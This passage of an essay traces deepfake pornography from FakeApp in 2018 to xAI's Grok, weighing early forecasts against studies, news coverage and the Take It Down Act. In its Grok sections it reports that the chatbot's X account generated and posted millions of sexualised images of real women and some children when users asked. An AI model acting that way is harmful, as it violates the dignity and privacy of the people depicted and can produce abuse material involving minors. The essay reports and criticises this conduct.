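The reporting plausibly brought in some new makers, but the growth doesn't prove it. FakeApp had been out for more than two weeks by then, and a program that made face-swapping easier would have attracted users anyway. Other outlets also quickly repeated the name. Separating these effects would require daily download figures, ideally with a record of where each visitor came from, but the developer gave only a total. The creator in the Twitch case reportedly called the scandal "the best advertisement I could ever ask for", which shows that publicity can bring customers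 to a deepfake maker, but that was five years later and involved a paid service.

The publicity also worked against the makers. Discord closed its group after a reporter asked about it, and Vice says Twitter, Gfycat and Reddit came out against the material after Motherboard found it on their sites. Two weeks after the FakeApp article, the main forum was gone. But a reporter can name a program to a company privately, so these outcomes are a better argument for investigating FakeApp than for naming it publicly.

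Some journalists later became more careful. When Karen Hao wrote in MIT Technology Review about a website that put women into porn videos with one click, the magazine did not name it, so readers could understand the danger without knowing where to find the site. The University of Notre Dame's short summary of the article, *A horrifying new AI app swaps women into porn videos*, does not name the site either.

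404 Media has also withheld names at times. But in a May 2026 story there, Cole named the app that a boy at a Pennsylvania high school had allegedly used to make sexual images of five classmates. He had bought his subscription through Apple's App Store. From the name, readers could learn which product Apple was distributing and parents could learn what to look for on a phone, but other students could also learn what to download.

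## Which of the 2018 warnings came true?

Cole's first two articles on deepfakes contained four forecasts that can be checked against later events. Cole herself expected amateurs to make fake sex tapes of people they wanted to harass. FakeApp's developer promised that people would be able to swap faces by pressing one button. Champandard thought that within a few months people would be unable to tell forgeries from real footage, and Johnson warned that widely available forgery would undermine trust.

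### One-button tools

The developer set no date for his one-button version, but someone else released a similar tool about 17 months after the FakeApp article. In June 2019 Cole reported on DeepNude, a program that turned one photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude in about half a minute. Its maker withdrew it a day later, but others soon offered similar tools, now known as nudify apps. Eckersley's 2017 prediction that easy tools would be widespread within a year or two was nearly right.

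By the end of 2025, users no longer needed a special program. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on X, formerly Twitter. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, for The New York Times, that around New Year users flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. The chatbot posted the results publicly.

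| Tool | Pictures of the target | Time | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| FakeApp (2018) | Hundreds or more | 8 to 12 hours | Gathers pictures, trains a network, adjusts the result |
| DeepNude (2019) | One | About 30 seconds | Opens a photograph in the program |
| Grok on X (2025–26) | One, often already on X | No training | Types a short request |

The comparison is slightly unfair, because FakeApp made videos, while DeepNude and Grok's account on X mostly produced still pictures. But newer tools can also make videos, and they need only a single photograph. Indicator's *More than 640 students have been targeted by AI nudifiers* describes an advertisement on Meta's platforms for a tool that would turn "one picture of a beautiful woman" into a nude video.

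The best-known figure for the Grok episode comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, which estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had posted and used an AI tool to sort them. According to the group's table, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces, 12,995 of them were sexualised. The rest is multiplication:

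12,995 ÷ 20,000 ≈ 65 per cent, and 65 per cent of 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

With a sample that large, chance would shift the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The definition of a sexualised image matters much more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the group counted people in underwear or swimwear and did not look at the users' requests. The total includes pictures that Grok invented from text and any that people made of themselves, so it is not a count of women undressed without permission. The same method gave about 23,000 sexualised images of children, but that figure rests on only 101 images in the sample, so chance could move it by about a fifth.

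Other counts were similar. The Times used two AI models on 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that there were 1.8 million sexualised images of women. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud found people in minimal clothing in 53 per cent of 20,000 images from the last week of December and New Year's Day. About four-fifths of those people appeared to be women. The requests are better evidence of intent. *Grok'd*, a quick analysis by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), examined 1,625 requests for abusive images and found that 72 per cent concerned women, nearly all of them sexualised. Because the researchers selected only abusive requests, their data can't show how common such requests were.

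The one-button forecast came true. Conger and colleagues compared Grok with MrDeepFakes, a website that opened in 2018 after Reddit's ban and became one of the largest of its kind. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people. It closed in May 2025, saying that an essential service provider had dropped it. The totals do not measure equal amounts of harm, because a bikini picture is different from a pornographic video, but Grok produced far more items in days than the site had collected in five years.

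### Private targets

Cole's forecast partly came true within weeks, when Motherboard found users asking how to make fakes of classmates and former girlfriends. Nobody could say in 2018 how many would succeed.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on a popular site for sharing AI image models. Most were small add-ons that teach a general image generator to draw one particular person. Users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since November 2022. The collection closely resembled the public library of faces that FakeApp's developer had imagined, but it used different technology. Despite their size, these figures are limited evidence of whether the 2018 warnings came true.

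The researchers then examined 2,083 models of identifiable people, on that site and a second one, and judged from the names that 96 per cent depicted women. That percentage covers only this smaller group, from which they had already removed little-used models. They worked entirely from names, tags and descriptions, and for ethical reasons generated no images. Few of the celebrity models had an openly sexual tag such as "nude", though about one in seven had the tag "sexy". The site banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid openly sexual tags. Download counts also don't measure the number of victims or users.

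Most of the people in the collection were famous, so it is weak evidence about private targets. Of the 100 most popular models, 46 showed women from film and television and 25 showed musicians. But the researchers also found an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers in the collection, and making a model took little enough effort that private people could be targeted too. Some uploaders had needed only 20 pictures of a person, which many people have online, and according to one tutorial, training would take 15 minutes on a powerful consumer graphics card. The site banned content showing real people in May 2025, but the method still works on a home computer.

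Evidence from schools is more direct. In April 2026 Indicator and WIRED published a map of 88 cases in 28 countries in which somebody had used AI tools to "undress" girls and young women connected with schools. The cases affected more than 640 children. The map relies on press reports, so it misses any case that a family or school kept quiet, and many of the reports don't give the number of victims. It probably also reflects where local journalists cover such stories. Indicator says the true number is much higher and cites a UNICEF estimate of as many as 1.2 million child victims in 11 countries. The map shows that the problem is widespread but can't be used to estimate how often it happens.

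Cole's 404 Media investigation, *How Deepfakes Tore a High School Apart*, follows the case of the boy and his five classmates at the Pennsylvania high school, drawing on parents' accounts, emails and messages between students. The school already had policies on harassment and sexual violence, and the state had criminalised malicious deepfakes in 2024. Parents nevertheless told her that administrators had failed the students in the following weeks, and the school and the police gave conflicting accounts. The case shows that a rule may help little if the adults responsible do not know how to apply it, though one school can't represent the rest and parents are only one side of the dispute.

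This happens to adults too. In April 2026 a man from Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to crimes that included a campaign against at least six women. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he sent the women real and AI-generated nude images of themselves, and sent a fake pornographic video of at least one of them to her co-workers. Cole had foreseen this kind of harassment, and her forecast is the one of the four that most clearly came true.

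### Could people still spot the fakes?

Champandard was wrong about the timing. His "few months" would have ended in the spring of 2018, but Cole still found even the good clips only fairly believable that June.

He looks better over a longer period. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with about 86,000 participants. People classified the material correctly about 56 per cent of the time overall and 57 per cent of the time for video, when guessing would give 50. Neither result was clearly better than chance. Results varied a lot between experiments, since some used polished fakes and others used crude ones. Participants also usually knew to look for fakes, unlike people scrolling through a social network. The papers mostly predate the image and video generators of 2025 and 2026, which have probably made the task harder.

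Even so, plenty of recent fakes are easy to recognise. 404 Media's *The Most Dejected I've Ever Felt* (2026) describes a woman whose harassers used Grok-made nudes of her on an account in her name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography. A friend who warned her thought the pictures might be AI because "they don't look real". As with the Gadot video in 2017, visible flaws did not prevent harm. Champandard was roughly right about where the technology was going, but the victims' experience depended less on realism than he might have expected.

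### Did people stop trusting recordings?

Johnson's warning is the hardest to judge because it has two parts, that fakes might fool people and that their existence might let people dismiss what is real.

Political fakes have become ordinary. Axios' *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026) describes an AI-generated ad against Republican congressman Thomas Massie that showed him checking into a hotel room with Democratic congresswomen Ilhan Omar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The ad caused outrage, which suggests that many viewers knew it was fake. It was also a sexual insinuation about two women in politics, so Cole's complaint that the press treated sexual and political deepfakes as separate subjects applies to it. As of September 2025, Congress had passed no law against political deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *Congress, states crack down on AI sexual deepfakes*.

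Politicians have also begun to dismiss real videos as fake, as MetaFilter readers predicted in 2018. In September 2025 Donald Trump said that a video of someone throwing objects from a White House window was probably AI, although his press office had already treated it as genuine. He added that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether the excuse works, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned of a politician's scandal, and some were then told that the politician had called the story misinformation. This claim won back some support among people who had only read about the scandal, but it largely failed among those who had seen a video. It did not lower general trust in the media. These results count against the strong form of Johnson's warning,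 since video remained persuasive even after somebody had called it fake. But the surveys took place before convincing video generators were in everyday use, and a single denial in a survey is much weaker than years of denials. Johnson was right that forgery would be available to nearly everybody. The collapse of trust she feared has not clearly happened, though it may be under way.

### Companies as suppliers

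In 2018 anonymous hobbyists made the deepfakes, and the big platforms decided whether to ban them. Nobody in Cole's early articles predicted that a platform would make the images itself. Twitter banned deepfake porn in February 2018. Eight years later the network, renamed X and under a new owner, was publishing sexualised pictures of real people from its own chatbot's account.

Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told the Times that earlier nudifying tools had never had Grok's "distribution, ease of use or the integration into a large platform". The numbers support him. Grok's account posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from that date. X first limited image creation by the account to paying users, who, as Engadget points out, could still make abusive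 images. About a week later it barred the account from making pictures of real people in revealing clothes. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, and people were still using Grok to make sexual deepfakes in June 2026.

Apple and Google kept Grok in their app stores throughout, even though they had removed similar apps by smaller developers. According to 404 Media's *Apple's Huge "Dual Use" Face Swap App Problem Is Not Going Away*, some face-swapping apps look innocent in Apple's store but advertise elsewhere that they can make non-consensual intimate imagery, so a reviewer who looks only at the store listing would see nothing wrong. Cole has also reported on research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which found that X and search engines readily lead people to such tools.

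FakeApp was free, and its developer said it earned him very little. The boy in Pennsylvania told friends he had spent $250 on his app. Companies that take a share of subscriptions or sell advertising can profit from these tools without building them, but they are much easier to find and regulate than an anonymous Reddit user.

### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, created the federal crime that Harris had called for in 2019. The law covers real intimate images as well as fakes. According to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026), it is a crime to publish a sexually explicit forgery of an identifiable adult without consent if the forgery is not a matter of public concern and the publisher intends or causes harm. This closes the gap that Franks and Citron described in 2018, because prosecutors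 no longer have to show that the picture reveals the victim's real body.

Since 19 May 2026, the Act's second part has required platforms to offer a way to request an image's removal, and to take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, enforces this rule. The FTC (2026) said it had written to 15 large companies, including Apple, Meta, Reddit and X. Victims now have a deadline they never had with Gfycat, but they still have to find the images first, as they did under Reddit's 2018 policy. They may also need to make a new request for a slightly altered copy.

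Prosecutors have used the criminal part of the Take It Down Act. The Ohio man is believed to be the first person convicted under it, and he received 15 years, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene material depicting children, so his sentence is a poor guide to the penalty for publishing a deepfake alone. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports experts' warnings that such cases are getting harder to prosecute. In June 2026 the authorities seized two domains that hosted sexual fakes of famous women, the first seizure under the Act. French investigators, who arrested a suspected administrator in Nice, counted about 14,000 people in the sites' pictures and videos.

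Enforcement against platforms has been milder. Soon after the Act's removal rule took effect, the FTC warned 12 companies with nudify tools that they appeared to lack a process for removal requests and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. That September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for people whose requests had gone unanswered. No case against a platform seems to have followed by early December. Oddly, the warning letters also suggest that a nudify service can satisfy this rule by adding a complaints form and answering it on time.

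Some critics shared the law's aim but opposed its methods. Reason's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Good Intentions* quotes Jason Kelley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who called such takedown systems "ripe for abuse", and reports that a group working for victims refused to support the bill, though it had backed similar ones. A platform that has 48 hours to act and faces a fine for missing the deadline will often find it safer to delete a lawful picture than to investigate a false complaint.

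Minnesota went further and banned nudification technology itself. xAI sued to block the law. Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for the company or for such apps, but thinks xAI has a good case because the ban is far too broad. The lawsuit may test Spivak's view that the First Amendment rules out regulating the technology.

Cole sounded tired of the subject by January 2026, when she wrote in 404 Media's *Grok's AI Sexual Abuse Didn't Come Out of Nowhere* that society's view of this material had barely changed and that, although somebody occasionally goes to jail, "the industry is bigger than ever". Her point about the industry still holds, but her complaint about the law is a little dated because she was writing before the first conviction under the Act and before the removal rule took effect.

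Cole has also continued to cover the concerns of adult performers like those she interviewed in 2017. In *Laws About Deepfakes Can't Leave Sex Workers Behind*, written for 404 Media while federal bills were still under discussion, she reminds lawmakers that every deepfake contains at least two people. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, published on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that one reading of the law would leave out sex workers and adult creators, whose material others often republish without permission. The law's ban on forgeries protects people whom viewers can identify. This includes the woman whose face appears in the video, but the performer whose face was replaced would probably struggle to show that the ban protects her too.
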